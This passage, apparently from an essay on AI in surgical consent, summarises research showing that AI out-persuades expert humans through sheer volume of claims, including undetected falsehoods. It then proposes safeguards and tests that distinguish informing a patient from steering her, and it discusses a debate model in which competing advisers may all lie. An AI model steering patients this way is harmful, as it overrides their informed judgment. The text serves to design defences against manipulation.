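*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong this influence can be. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first study typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated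 to politics.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for a £1,000 prize. Their coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of humans.

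In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that the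 persuader had lied or made things up.

When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring for surgery, because the patient only has to stay convinced until the operation starts.

These results don't show that an AI could move a patient's estimate of her own survival by a similar amount. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy with strangers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A patient has more at stake and can ask her doctor. But if developers rewarded a hospital AI each time a patient consented, they would be training it to persuade too, even if they didn't intend to.

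### Safeguards that separate informing from steering

An AI is informing the patient rather than steering her if she would still accept her new estimate after learning how the AI chose what to tell her. A hospital can't directly observe whether she would, but it can design the AI to meet this standard and test it.

The system that talks to the patient should gain nothing from her consent. Its developers should reward it for leaving people with accurate estimates, and the hospital should finalize the forecast before the conversation starts. Otherwise, the system could inflate the forecast to 0.95 for a patient who seemed likely to discount it.

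The hospital can then test the system on past cases with known results. Suppose volunteers read the records of former patients and first give every operation a 0.6 chance of success. After talking to an AI that informs them, their average estimate might rise to 0.8 for operations that succeeded and fall to 0.3 for those that failed. An AI that steers them towards surgery might raise it to 0.8 for both. The hospital can't tell the two systems apart by the rate of consent alone, because either could persuade many people.

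A second test is to change the patient's recorded utilities while keeping the medical evidence the same. The AI may reasonably discuss different topics with someone who cares more about walking. But it is arguing for a conclusion if it presents more of the evidence for surgery when the combined decision is to operate, and more of the evidence against surgery when the decision is not to.

Since people are poor at noticing false claims, someone other than the patient has to check them. Limiting the AI to a few facts that she or her doctor can verify makes this easier, but someone also has to check what it left out. Slowing the AI down is a weaker safeguard. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the slowed AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters, and people felt they had learned less from it.

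A second AI that argues against surgery could expose omissions, but it wouldn't guarantee honesty. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, models advisers who know the truth and want the human to choose their answer. The human ignores how they select their evidence. If she initially gives the true answer a probability of 0.2 and a false one 0.8, and one piece of evidence multiplies an answer's weight by about 2.7, a lone adviser can't persuade her of the truth and will support the falsehood. Competition helps only under some conditions. For example, when advisers slightly prefer her to be wrong and the truth is slightly easier to support, they all tell the truth if their number is even and all lie if it is odd.

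If the patient's illness allows it, the hospital should also wait a few days after she changes her mind, then ask her again without the AI present. She should be able to give her own estimate and say what evidence changed it. If her estimate is back at 0.6, she is refusing again, and the AI shouldn't be allowed to keep repeating the conversation until she agrees.
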